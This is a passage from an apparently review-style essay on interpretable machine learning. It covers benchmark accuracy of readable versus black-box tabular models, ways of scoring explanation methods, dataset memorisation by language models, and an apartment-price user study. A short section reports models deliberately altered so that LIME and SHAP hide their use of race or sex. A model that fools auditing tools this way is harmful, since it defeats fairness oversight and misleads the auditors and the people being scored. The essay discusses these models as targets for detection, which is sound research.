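| LimiX-2 | 4.1% | 1.0% |

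As a rough illustration, suppose the best method reaches an AUC of 0.900 on a yes-or-no task. If the averages in the table applied to that task, LightGBM would reach about 0.876, the EBM 0.872 and the linear model 0.853. Many institutions would accept the EBM's AUC being 0.004 lower than LightGBM's for a model they can read. On tasks that predict a number, the EBM's error would be about 7% larger than LightGBM's.

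Tuning also affects the result. With default settings, the EBM (rated 1,192) and LightGBM (1,184) are about equal overall, and the EBM is ahead on categories. Tuning and combining several versions of a model adds 227 points to LightGBM's rating but only 63 to the EBM's. A comparison using default settings could therefore show a tie that would disappear with more work on the black box.

Kumo-Tabular and LimiX-2 are tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance on many other tables. Given a new table, the network takes the labelled rows as part of its input and predicts the missing labels directly. These models now lead the ranking by a wide margin. In the illustration above, LimiX-2 would reach an AUC of 0.896, so the gap between it and LightGBM is five times the gap between LightGBM and the EBM. In November 2026, *Seldon TFM family* (2026) still ranked a version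 of LimiX-2 first and Kumo-Tabular second.

When TabArena began in June 2025, the best method's error was 14.4% lower than the EBM's on average, and by October 2026 it was 20.6% lower. Most of the tables and models in Kruschel's study may still be good, but showing that an interpretable model is as accurate as a black box now requires comparing it with newer black boxes. Rudin's claim about accuracy holds up fairly well against boosted trees, even on tables with up to 150,000 rows, but much less well against the newest models.

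These results don't show how interpretable models compare with black boxes on messier data. TabArena accepts only tables that researchers can fairly split at random into training and test rows, which excluded 68 otherwise suitable datasets, for example because the order of events mattered. A second benchmark, BeyondArena, has 142 tables, and *Seldon TFM family* reports that 103 of them use random splits. The BeyondArena ranking in *TabAbax* does not include EBM, and its only interpretable models are linear ones, which rank near the bottom.

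The foundation models' lead may not carry over either. *TabAbax* warns that wrongly labelled rows or a change in the population can silently worsen such a model's predictions, and that its own model may do less well on noisy real data. TabArena also leaves out feature engineering (building better columns from the existing ones), and Erickson and colleagues say that including it could change the ranking. Rudin expected this kind of work to improve readable models.

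### Equally accurate models with different reasons

The Rashomon set is the collection of models that predict about equally well on the same data. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. In symbols, it is

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{ f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \}$$

where $F$ is the family of models under consideration, $L$ the error, $f^*$ the best model and $\varepsilon$ the extra error that the researcher will tolerate. Rudin used the idea to explain why readable models do so well: if many models are nearly as good as the best, at least one of them is likely to be simple. But a large set also makes the reasons behind a prediction less certain. Consider 100 invented patients:

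| Typical angina | Angina during exercise test | Patients | Have the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 40 | 36 |
| yes | no | 10 | 5 |
| no | yes | 10 | 5 |
| no | no | 40 | 4 |

One model predicts disease for everyone with typical angina, regardless of the exercise test. Another predicts it for everyone with angina during the test, regardless of symptoms. Each classifies 82 patients correctly, and no rule based on these two features can do better. Both models predict disease for a patient with both signs, but a feature attribution gives all the credit to typical angina for the first model and to the exercise test for the second. Both attributions are faithful, and both models are as readable as a model can be, yet a doctor who saw only one of them might conclude that the other sign was unimportant. The choice of model also changes the prediction for the 20 patients who have just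 one of the signs.

In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) asked whether explanations score higher when they reveal differences between the models in such a set. They define the set by similar predictions, which is stricter than similar accuracy. In their example, one linear model gives two features weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.3. Several common scores check only whether an explanation has the features in the right order and with the right signs. An explanation therefore gets the same result on these scores for both models, although the first feature matters relatively more in the first model.

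Rawal and colleagues propose a score called AXE. For each row, it takes the features an explanation lists as most important, finds the rows most similar on those features alone, and checks whether the model's predictions for those rows match its prediction for the original row. On the 100 invented patients, "typical angina" scores 100% as an explanation of the first model. "Angina during the exercise test" scores 80%, because 20 patients have one sign without the other.

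AXE, which scores explanations, was tested on ten models trained on credit and crime data. Each model relied on a protected feature, such as race or sex, but had been altered so that LIME or SHAP would point to a harmless feature instead. AXE scored the correct explanation higher than the misleading one in all ten cases. Two older scores, which change a feature's value and measure how far the prediction moves, did worse: one failed in three cases and the other in seven.

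This was a fairly easy test, since each model depended on a single feature and the researchers wrote the competing explanations themselves. AXE is also limited because it uses only the model's predictions for rows in the table. If every patient had either both signs or neither, the two angina models would agree about everyone and both explanations would score 100%. Much the same applies to sex and "husband" in Adult, which overlap heavily. The data may not contain the cases on which two models disagree, and the difference would then appear only after deployment, when a patient with just one of the signs arrives.

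### The asthma patients and the people who knew about them

In the 1990s, a research team trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat those at low risk at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a set of readable rules trained on the same data included one that asthma lowered the risk of death. Doctors could explain that hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment made them less likely to die than other patients. Sending them home because a model had learned this pattern would have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk.

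The team decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned that asthma lowered the risk, and it might have learned other patterns that nobody could see. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with an additive model closely related to the EBM. It was about as accurate as the best black boxes they tried and learned the same pattern about asthma. But the asthma term was visible on a plot, and the researchers could remove or correct it without retraining the model.

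No accuracy score would have exposed the problem, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. The case is strong evidence for the value of readable models, but it does not prove that a post-hoc method would have missed the pattern. A feature attribution might also have shown asthma lowering the prediction. Recognizing the problem also required a reader who knew how the hospitals treated patients with asthma. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) similarly judge the relevance of an interpretation by its human audience.

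Public benchmarks rarely have such a reader. A cardiologist's medical knowledge alone is not enough for the heart disease table, since medical reasons have been published for chest pain results that were backwards. The asthma pattern came to light because people knew what had happened to the patients in the data. A similar reader for Cleveland would need to know how the clinic chose patients for angiography in the 1980s and how it coded their pain. Pattabhi had to reconstruct part of this from a study published 40 years earlier.

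Curators can catch some problems in a dataset, such as a leaked label or an unsuitable split. For TabArena, two researchers inspected the candidate datasets by hand, published their notes and invited others to challenge them. But a curator would not learn from a table that one group of patients had gone straight to intensive care. For Adult, the best substitute for such first-hand knowledge is the Census Bureau's documentation, which can explain what a column means but not why a particular person earned more. With Ames, a researcher can go further and ask the city assessor's office how it rated a particular property.

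## Scoring explanation methods without human users

The Adult dataset records which people had high incomes, so researchers can check a model's predictions against those records. They cannot check an explanation in the same way, because no column records how much each feature contributed to a black box's prediction. This matters more because explanation methods can disagree. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, used four methods to explain one neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. Two of them were SHAP and integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference row to the patient's row. Glucose raised the prediction according to both methods, but body mass index lowered it according to SHAP and raised it according to integrated gradients.

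Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, calls it circular to trust an explanation because most methods agree on it or because an expert finds it plausible. Methods can agree because they share a flaw, and the heart disease papers in Pattabhi's sample show how easily authors find medical reasons for a backwards result.

These datasets don't include correct explanations for a model's predictions, so researchers test explanations indirectly. They remove features and measure how the prediction changes, check whether the explanation stays similar when the input changes slightly, compare it with the coefficients of an interpretable model, or create synthetic data for which they know the correct explanation. Each method depends on what researchers count as the correct share of a prediction for each feature.

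### Two correct answers for one prediction

The Adult dataset codes each person's education twice, for example as "Bachelors" and as 13. Suppose a model uses only the first copy, centred so that its mean is 0, and outputs that value. If one woman's value is 1, her prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0, so the Shapley values of the two copies must add up to 1.

The division depends on how the program fills in the first copy when it is given only the second, since the model needs values for both. The program can draw values from the overall data, which gives an average of 0, or only from people whose second copy matches hers, which gives an average of 1 because they all have her education.

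| Known so far | Prediction, filling in from everyone | Prediction, filling in from matching people |
|---|---|---|
| neither copy | 0 | 0 |
| first copy only | 1 | 1 |
| second copy only | 0 | 1 |
| both copies | 1 | 1 |
| **Share of the first copy** | **1** | **0.5** |
| **Share of the second copy** | **0** | **0.5** |

Filling in hidden columns from everyone produces marginal Shapley values, and filling them in from matching people produces conditional ones. Both follow the Shapley formula. The marginal values show which columns the model uses. Changing the second copy would not change her prediction, so its share is 0. The conditional values show how much each column reveals about the prediction, and either copy alone reveals all of it.

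An auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden column needs marginal values, because conditional values can be nonzero for a column the model ignores, as happened with body mass index in the health survey model. But if a model uses "husband" and ignores the sex column, the marginal value for sex is 0, even though "husband" indicates the person's sex. Only conditional values would hint at that connection.

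Each choice also has a practical drawback. Filling in from everyone creates impossible rows, like the California homes in the Pacific. The model in this example uses only one of the two copies, so a mismatch between them doesn't affect it, but a model that uses both might respond unpredictably. Filling in from matching people requires enough matches for every combination of known features. Adult's 14 features have 16,384 such combinations, and many have few or no matches.

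Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight definitions of the Shapley value that differ only in how they fill in missing features, and none was best on every score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a checklist on which authors would report how they fill in missing features and how they group columns. Grouping matters on Adult because software often gives each category its own column, which turns 14 features into about 100.

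### Removing features in order of importance

If an explanation has found the features that matter, then removing them, most important first, should quickly make the model unsure. This is the deletion test. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues score it as

$$1 - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{H(x^{(k)}) - H(x^{(0)})}{H(x^{(d)}) - H(x^{(0)})}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $x^{(k)}$ is the row after the removal of the $k$ most important ones, and $H$ is the entropy of the prediction, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no label, entropy is highest when the predicted chance is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%. Each fraction is the part of the total rise in uncertainty that has happened after $k$ removals. A lower score is better.

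In an invented example with three features, the entropy is 0.20 with all of them and 0.80 with none:

| Order of removal | After one | After two | After three | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| most important first | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| least important first | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

This version of the test can miss large changes in a prediction. If removing a woman's marital status moves her predicted chance of a high income from 90% to 10%, the entropy stays the same, so the measured effect is zero. The test also needs values to replace the removed ones, which again means choosing between marginal and conditional filling-in.

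*OpenXAI* uses a gentler version. Instead of removing the top features, the software adds a little random noise to them and measures how far the predicted probability moves:

$$\text{PGI} = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[\,|f(x) - f(x')|\,\bigr]$$

Here $x'$ is a noisy copy of the row $x$. PGI stands for prediction gap on important features, and a large gap is good. A companion score, PGU, adds the noise to the unimportant features instead, so a small gap is good.

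Rawal and colleagues show that the amount of noise can determine whether PGI distinguishes a correct explanation from a wrong one. They generated data in four clusters and used a model that answers "yes" whenever one feature is above zero. For a row well above zero, a little noise never changes the answer, so PGI is 0 for both the correct and the wrong explanation. More noise gives the two explanations different scores, but it also creates rows unlike any in the data. The same would happen with a decision tree on Adult that changes its answer only at a capital gain of $5,119.

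They also argue that the definition of such a score determines which method does best on it. Suppose a score measures how well a straight line predicts the model's output on rows scattered around a person. The best explanation is then the line fitted to those rows, which is essentially LIME. If the scatter shrinks towards zero, the best explanation becomes the gradient, the model's slope at that point. If the rows come from swapping some of the person's values for averages, with suitable weights, the best explanation is SHAP. A method may therefore score highly only because it is defined in the same way as the score.

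Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) tests avoid running a model on rows unlike its training data. Researchers delete the features that an explanation ranks highest from the whole table, train a new model and measure how much accuracy it loses. This is slow, and it fails when columns overlap. If a table records education in two columns and researchers delete the one the old model used, the new model can use the other and lose no accuracy, so a correct explanation looks wrong. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) warn about correlated features for this reason in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*.

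Katakam ran a remove-and-retrain test on a version of Adult with 104 columns, which appears to include both copies of education. The score is the area under the accuracy curve as the share of deleted columns rises from zero to a half, and lower is better. Five methods scored between 0.394 and 0.401, a difference of about 1.7% that Katakam describes as a near-tie. But this test leaves little room for methods to differ on Adult. Always predicting low income is right about 76% of the time, so the area could hardly fall below 0.38, and it would be about 0.41 if deleting columns didn't reduce accuracy at all. The difference between the methods is about a quarter of that range.

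### Agreement with the coefficients of a known model

A logistic regression has visible coefficients, so OpenXAI uses them as the correct explanation. Its makers trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each table, ran six attribution methods on up to 1,000 test rows, and measured how closely each method's ranking matched the regression's coefficients. These are some of the results for the regression on Adult:

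| Method | Overlap with the top coefficients | Pairs of features in the same order | PGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.999 | 100% | 0.124 |
| LIME | 0.924 | 88% | 0.126 |
| SHAP | 0.363 | 63% | 0.062 |
| Random numbers | 0.188 | 50% | 0.043 |

In a logistic regression, the gradient for each feature is its coefficient multiplied by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. That factor is the same for every feature, so the gradient always ranks the features in the same order as the coefficients. Its near-perfect score therefore shows little more than that the software works.

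SHAP's low score has a similar cause. Suppose two standardized features, working hours and education, have coefficients of 1.0 and 0.5. A man works average hours and has an education two units above average. On the log-odds scale, his marginal Shapley values are 1.0 × 0 = 0 for hours and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 for education. Education therefore ranks first by SHAP value, even though hours has the larger coefficient. Both rankings are correct, because the coefficients measure the effect of a small change in each feature, while the SHAP values measure how much each feature contributes to the difference between his prediction and the average.

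*OpenXAI* presents these results as a way to identify the limitations of explanation methods. Rawal and colleagues object that it compares everyone's explanation with the same list, although these explanations ought to differ between individuals. They are right about SHAP, but the test is fairer to LIME because LIME tries to estimate slopes near a row. LIME's 88% partly reflects real error.

Because the gradient and the coefficients rank the features identically, the table also measures disagreement between methods. SHAP and the gradient put only 63% of pairs of features in the same order, compared with 50% expected from random scores. Using both methods to explain this very simple model would often produce two different lists of reasons for the same person.

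Neural networks have no such coefficients, so OpenXAI can score explanations of them only with tests such as PGI and PGU. It can compare explanations with a known answer only for models that people can already interpret.

### Stability under small changes

An explanation that changes completely when someone's age changes by a month is hard to trust. OpenXAI measures this with relative input stability:

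$$\text{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert e_x - e_{x'} \rVert / \lVert e_x \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert / \lVert x \rVert}$$

Here $x'$ is a nearby row with the same predicted class as $x$, and $e_x$ and $e_{x'}$ are the explanations for the two rows. The ratio divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the input, and the score is the worst (largest) ratio among such rows. For a logistic regression on a table of German credit applicants, the logarithm of this score was −0.8 for integrated gradients, 9.6 for LIME, 10.0 for SHAP and 12.8 for random numbers.

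Stability scores do not measure accuracy. A program that gave everyone the explanation "age, then education" would get a perfect score of zero without running the model. And if a model's output changes sharply between two nearby rows, a faithful explanation should sometimes change sharply too.

A more basic question is whether a method gives the same explanation twice for the same row. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP repeatedly in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* and found that it often does not. In their opening example, a model refuses a loan with high confidence. One run of SHAP gives the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the main reasons. The next run, for the same model and applicant, gives savings, checking account status and credit history.

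SHAP's feature rankings can differ between runs because it usually fills in missing features from a small random sample of rows. Hwang and colleagues drew five samples of 100 rows for each of four tables and compared the resulting rankings in pairs. They counted how often the top three features differed by more than a reference level, which they derived from randomly perturbed rankings. With one type of neural network, the difference exceeded this level in 24% of comparisons on ACSIncome data from Virginia, 28% on German credit, 30% on diabetes and 49% on a larger credit table. The top feature differed in 43% of comparisons on the larger credit table.

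A standard distance between the two sets of shares detected almost none of this, with the percentage above the reference level rounding to zero. A tiny change is enough to swap two features with shares of 0.051 and 0.050, and a customer who receives a list of main reasons sees the new order but not how small the change was. High confidence in the prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation either.

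Replacing the random background rows with a few typical ones made repeated runs agree much more with each other. But on the larger credit table, the top three features then differed from those based on the whole training set by more than the reference level in 78% to 90% of comparisons, so the agreement was misleading. Changing the background rows changes what the explanation measures, much as it did for the two copies of education. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread over several runs, though one run on the larger table's 9,000 test rows took about 24 hours on a graphics processor.

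### Invented data with known answers

If researchers invent the data, they can know more than any real table reveals. XAI-Bench, the library that Liu and colleagues released, generates features from a known distribution, so the software can calculate exact conditional Shapley values for whatever model someone trains. It also lets researchers set how strongly the features correlate. For two normally distributed features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the expected value of one given the other is

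$$\mathbb{E}[x_1 \mid x_2] = \rho\, x_2$$

In the education example, this makes the conditional shares $1 - \rho/2$ and $\rho/2$ when both values are 1. With no correlation they are 1 and 0, the same as the marginal shares. At a correlation of 0.5 they are 0.75 and 0.25, and for perfect copies they are 0.5 each.

Liu and colleagues tested several methods on a neural network trained on data with a correlation of 0.5:

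| Score | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | breakDown | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with exact Shapley values | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.53 | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Faithfulness | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Monotonicity | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.126 | 0.114 |

Faithfulness here means the correlation between the share an explanation assigns to each feature and how far the prediction moves when that feature alone is removed. Monotonicity measures whether features added in order of importance have effects that follow that order. Infidelity compares the change in the prediction when noise is added to the input with the change the explanation implies.

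The best method depends on the metric. SHAPR, a version of SHAP built for correlated features, comes closest to the exact Shapley values, MAPLE has the lowest infidelity, and breakDown is best on monotonicity but furthest from the Shapley values. On monotonicity, though, no method scores much differently from random numbers. Measuring closeness to the exact values also favours conditional methods, because those values are conditional. A perfect calculation of the marginal values for the two copies of education would give 1 and 0, and would be penalised for differing from the conditional values of 0.5 and 0.5.

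Faithfulness generally fell as the features became more correlated, and LIME's dropped by as much as 90% when the features were almost copies of one another. This is a useful warning for Adult, which has several overlapping columns, but it is also expected from the definition of faithfulness. If a model reads one of two identical columns, conditionally removing either one doesn't change the prediction, because the other supplies the same information. The correlation used to compute the score is then undefined.

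The OpenXAI paper criticizes XAI-Bench because a model may not use the features that produced the labels. Suppose the labels depend on features A and B, which correlate with C and D. A model could rely on C and D and still be accurate, and a correct explanation of it would then look wrong. This is a serious problem for any test that judges explanations against the rule that produced the labels. It does not affect XAI-Bench's comparison of explanations with Shapley values, because those values are calculated from the trained model.

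OpenXAI's own generator avoids the problem by making the features independent and placing the rows in well-separated clusters, each with its own list of important features. *OpenXAI* argues that the most accurate possible model must then use the intended features. A model trained in practice may be less accurate and may not use them. Making the features independent also removes the main difficulty of real tables, so a method could do well on this data and still mishandle related features such as sex and "husband".

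Another weakness of many invented tasks is that they use the same list of important features for every row. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out that a feature's contribution to a nonlinear function can vary from row to row, so it proposes working out the correct contributions for each row by intervening on the features.

Katakam's benchmark also has correct answers for each row. Each of its three tasks has 5,000 rows and 20 features, most of them irrelevant. The labels depend on a weighted sum of the features in the first task, on curves and a few products in the second, and mainly on products of pairs of features in the third. Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, ranked the features best on average in all three. But LIME was best at picking out the most important features on the first, linear task (91.5% correct, against 89.5%),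 SHAP was slightly ahead on the second, and AGOP-IxG came last on Adult. LIME's rank correlation with the correct answer fell from 0.70 on the linear task to 0.23 on the third.

These results have a weakness that OpenXAI identified: the explanations are scored against the rule behind the labels, which may differ from what the network learned. Katakam's networks matched the label of every training row, including the randomly disturbed labels, but of only about 84% to 92% of test rows. To fit the disturbed labels, they probably used some of the irrelevant features. On the second task, SHAP gave those features 41% of the credit and AGOP-IxG gave them 24%. This counts in favour of AGOP-IxG, but SHAP may only have described an overfitted network more accurately.

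In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that even a perfect description of the model is not enough for most purposes. In their example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because blood pressure rises with age, a good model adjusts the reading for age to make it more informative. LIME, SHAP and many other methods then assign age some importance, though age alone does not help predict who has the disease. A doctor might reject a sound model for using age, or conclude that age affects the disease. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define what a correct explanation is for each purpose before they build a method. Until then, a "known answer" may refer to the model's calculation, the rule behind the labels or a feature's link with the outcome.

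### What the scores catch

Despite these problems, the scores are useful, if only because they are easy to produce. OpenXAI compares six methods on up to 1,000 rows of each table with a few lines of code, and anyone can repeat the test. Liu and colleagues recommend their library for finding failures before trials with people, but say it does not replace such trials.

Scoring explanation methods without human users can reveal failures. In one test, breakDown and another method, L2X, matched the exact Shapley values no better than random numbers, so neither is a suitable fast substitute for them. Katakam's results are a good reason to distrust LIME when features interact.

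Tests with known answers can also reveal when a model has been built to deceive explanation methods. The altered models in the tests of AXE used a protected feature for real people but switched to a harmless one for the artificial rows that LIME and SHAP create. PGI and PGU, the two older scores that did worse than AXE, also use artificial rows. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports a test of such an altered model on the COMPAS criminal records. The researchers had built the model, so they knew the right answer. SHAP ranked the harmless feature first for 91% of people and race first for 2%, while LIME ranked the harmless feature first for everyone.

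A bad result on a suitable test is more informative than a good one. A method that claims to estimate slopes but gets them wrong for a logistic regression is unlikely to do better on a neural network. Passing shows only that the method can do one calculation on one kind of model, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that such scores poorly predict what helps analysts.

### Language models that have already read the tables

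Language models create another problem for these tests, because the tables are on the internet and may be in their training data. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, devised four tests of whether a model has memorized a table:

- Given the first rows of the file, can it continue with the next ones?
- Given some rows from a random place in the file, can it produce the next row?
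- Given a whole row except for one highly distinctive value, can it supply that value?
- Given rows from a random place, can it produce the very beginning of the next row?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, could continue the opening rows of the Adult and California housing tables. Those rows appear in many online notebooks. There was no evidence that either model had memorized random rows of these two tables, though GPT-4 could reproduce some smaller tables in full. Neither model showed signs of having memorized an ACSIncome table from 2022.

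Bordt and colleagues then disguised the data slightly, for example by renaming columns or changing digits that hardly affect the task. Accuracy fell by an average of six percentage points on tables the models had at least partly memorized, but did not fall on new ones. If the models had learned only the general pattern, the changes should have affected accuracy equally on both.

Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, repeated the memorization tests on smaller and openly available models. None of the six models in that comparison completed a row of Adult correctly in 250 attempts. Silvestri and colleagues argue that a model can benefit from having seen a table without being able to recite it. They wrote multiple-choice questions in which a model fills in hidden values or picks the real row out of five, and also used them on altered versions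 of each table, such as one with meaningless column names. They found evidence of earlier exposure for four of eight public tables, and say that their results contradict the apparent absence of memorization on Adult.

The basic criterion is lenient, since a model only has to beat random guessing. Someone who had never seen Adult could still choose "male" for a person listed as "husband". Beating the stricter baselines, which use the frequency of each value, is better evidence that a model has seen the dataset. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) gives a more direct sign of exposure. Qwen2.5-32b failed to list Adult's columns exactly, but identified the dataset by name and described its usual purpose.

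*The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) examined five papers on language models for tables and found that all used public datasets and none checked for contamination. It cites a 2025 finding that performance falls to near-random levels without meaningful names, and suggests that apparent skill may be memory. The fall alone does not show this, because removing the names also stops a model from using legitimate knowledge, such as the fact that graduates tend to earn more. Pattabhi's experiment with the names for chest pain is evidence against this explanation, since a model relying on its memory of the documented heart disease table should have done better with the wrong names, but the model did worse.

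When a language model is the predictor, memorization inflates its accuracy and makes comparisons with other models unfair. It also undermines any explanation of the model's predictions, because if the model reproduces the answer from a memorized row, a feature attribution shows which values helped identify that row, as with the duplicated heart patient records.

A language model may be able to write an explanation without using the model it is supposed to explain. Its training data probably includes many statements that education, marriage and capital gains predict income in Adult, so it could give those reasons for almost any model trained on that dataset. On heart disease, it could repeat the published claims about chest pain that are backwards. One check is to train a model that uses only working hours and see whether the explanation still mentions education.

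Some researchers may want to replace human participants with language models, which would make forward simulation almost free. On Adult, a language model might predict the output of the model being explained well by using memorized rows or the usual pattern, whether or not the explanation helped. People can also guess who earns a lot, but they have not seen the rows. Testing the language model without explanations gives a baseline, but if its predictions are already nearly always right, even an excellent explanation can improve them only slightly. A table newer than the language model's training data is safer. The 2022 ACSIncome data were new enough for GPT-4, but a 2026 model's training data may well include them.

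## An experiment on apartment prices with 3,800 participants

Scores computed without people cannot measure whether seeing how a model works improves decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), using four experiments in which 3,800 lay people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula and others did not, but the predictions for typical apartments were the same. People who saw a short formula were better at guessing the model's predictions but did not follow them more closely. When the model made a large mistake, people who saw the formula corrected it less in three of the four experiments.

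The researchers preregistered each experiment, meaning they publicly recorded their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data. This prevents researchers from choosing a hypothesis afterwards to fit the results.

### Four presentations of the same predictions

The apartments came from the Upper West Side of Manhattan, where they had sold between 2013 and 2015. Participants saw eight features of each one: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. One model used only two of these:

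$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

A second model kept these three numbers and added terms for the other six features. Each model explained 82% of the variation in prices. The researchers rounded the models' predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose typical apartments for which the two rounded predictions were the same.

The experiment randomly assigned participants to five groups. Four groups saw a model with either two or eight features, and with its coefficients either shown (an open model) or hidden (a black box). The fifth group had no model. Because assignment was random and the four versions made identical predictions, any systematic difference between the four model groups in how people treated the typical apartments must come from the presentation.

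For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each received a flat $2.50, however accurate their estimates were. They practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. Then came 12 new apartments without feedback, each in three steps:

1. The participant guessed what the model would predict.
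2. The participant saw the prediction and rated their confidence in it.
3. The participant estimated what the apartment had really sold for.

The answers give three measures:

$$\text{simulation error} = |m - u_m| \qquad \text{deviation} = |m - u_a| \qquad \text{prediction error} = |a - u_a|$$

Here $m$ is the model's prediction, $u_m$ the participant's guess at that prediction, $u_a$ the participant's own estimate of the price, and $a$ the actual price. The first measures forward simulation, which other researchers have tested with income data.

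One of the test apartments sold for $1.75 million, and the model predicted $1.6 million. Suppose a participant guesses that the model will predict $1.4 million and, after seeing its prediction, estimates that the apartment sold for $1.5 million. The simulation error is $200,000, the deviation $100,000 and the prediction error $250,000. The participant would have done better to accept the model's prediction. When the model badly overprices an apartment, a large deviation is usually a good sign, so the researchers used deviation on those apartments to measure how well people corrected the model's mistakes.

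### Easier to predict, but not followed more closely

The open two-feature model was the easiest to simulate (p < 0.001). The average simulation error differed by as much as $129,000 between groups. People who saw the open eight-feature model did worst, even though they had every number needed to calculate the prediction. Eight multiplications are probably too many for most people to do in their heads. This supports the earlier point that a visible formula can be hard to understand.

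Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to follow the open two-feature model more closely than the eight-feature black box on typical apartments. They found no significant difference (p = 0.5), although participants said they were slightly more confident in the open model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how closely people followed the models, so it could have missed a smaller one.

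On typical apartments, people who saw any of the four versions of the model made smaller errors than people without a model, but larger errors than the model alone. The version they saw made little difference to their accuracy. The largest gap between groups was about $16,000, or roughly 1% of the average price.

Participants' ability to predict the model improved greatly, but their ability to price an apartment hardly improved. Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked which simplified tasks predict success in real ones. On this evidence, forward simulation is a poor guide even to a closely related task with the same participants, which makes it a risky substitute for testing decisions.

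### A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

The researchers invented the last apartment so that both models would make the same large error, because no real apartment in their data had this effect. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature formula gives a price of $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the price would be $816,000, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000.

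The coefficient of $350,000 probably reflects more than the value of a bathroom. Among the 20 typical apartments in the experiment, all those with two bathrooms had at least two bedrooms and 1,140 square feet. A second bathroom is therefore partly a sign of a larger and more expensive home, much as a capital gain in Adult is partly a sign of other wealth. The formula works for ordinary apartments but fails for small ones with extra bathrooms.

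Participants who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those who could not (p = 0.003), although the researchers had expected them to notice the problem more easily. Those who saw the open two-feature model gave an average estimate of $1.48 million. The effect of showing the coefficients was not large. The variance tables that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published imply that it reduced the average deviation from the model's price by about $37,000, roughly a fifth of the standard deviation among participants.

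A milder test used a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, which had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model overpriced it by $541,000. A practice apartment of the same size with one bathroom had sold for $849,000. Having a model made participants price the two-bathroom apartment less accurately than participants without a model did.

The results for open models are hard to reconcile in this experiment. People who saw the coefficients were less accurate about the sale price (p < 0.001), but their deviation from the model did not differ significantly from that of people who saw a black box (p = 0.24). If an estimate lies between the sale price and the model's price, moving it away from one brings it closer to the other by the same amount. Some participants must therefore have given estimates outside that range, but the paper does not discuss this.

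### The same experiment at lower prices

Most Americans are not used to New York prices, so the participants might have relied on the model because they didn't know what an apartment there should cost. The second experiment divided the prices and maintenance fees by ten and recruited 750 new people.

The main results were the same. The open two-feature model was again the easiest to simulate, and people followed it no more closely than the eight-feature black box (p = 0.626). On the three-bathroom apartment, which the model now priced at $150,000, people who saw the coefficients again corrected its price less (p < 0.001). The published statistics imply a difference of about $6,700, proportionally nearly twice as large as in the first experiment. The researchers had predicted the direction this time, which makes the result stronger evidence than the first one. The small difference in stated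 confidence did not reappear.

### When people made their own estimates first

The third experiment used the original prices and 1,000 new participants. They estimated all 12 prices before they knew that a model was involved, then saw its predictions and could revise their answers. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, a standard measure of how far people move towards a suggestion:

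$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

In this formula, $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ the revised one and $m$ the model's prediction. If someone first estimates \$800,000, sees a prediction of \$1 million and changes the estimate to \$900,000, the weight is 0.5. Deviation alone does not show whether a person changed their mind or agreed with the model all along.

The average weight was between 0.55 and 0.64 in every group. It did not differ significantly between the open two-feature model and the eight-feature black box (p = 0.205), or between black-box predictions attributed to a model and those attributed to a "human expert" (p = 0.704).

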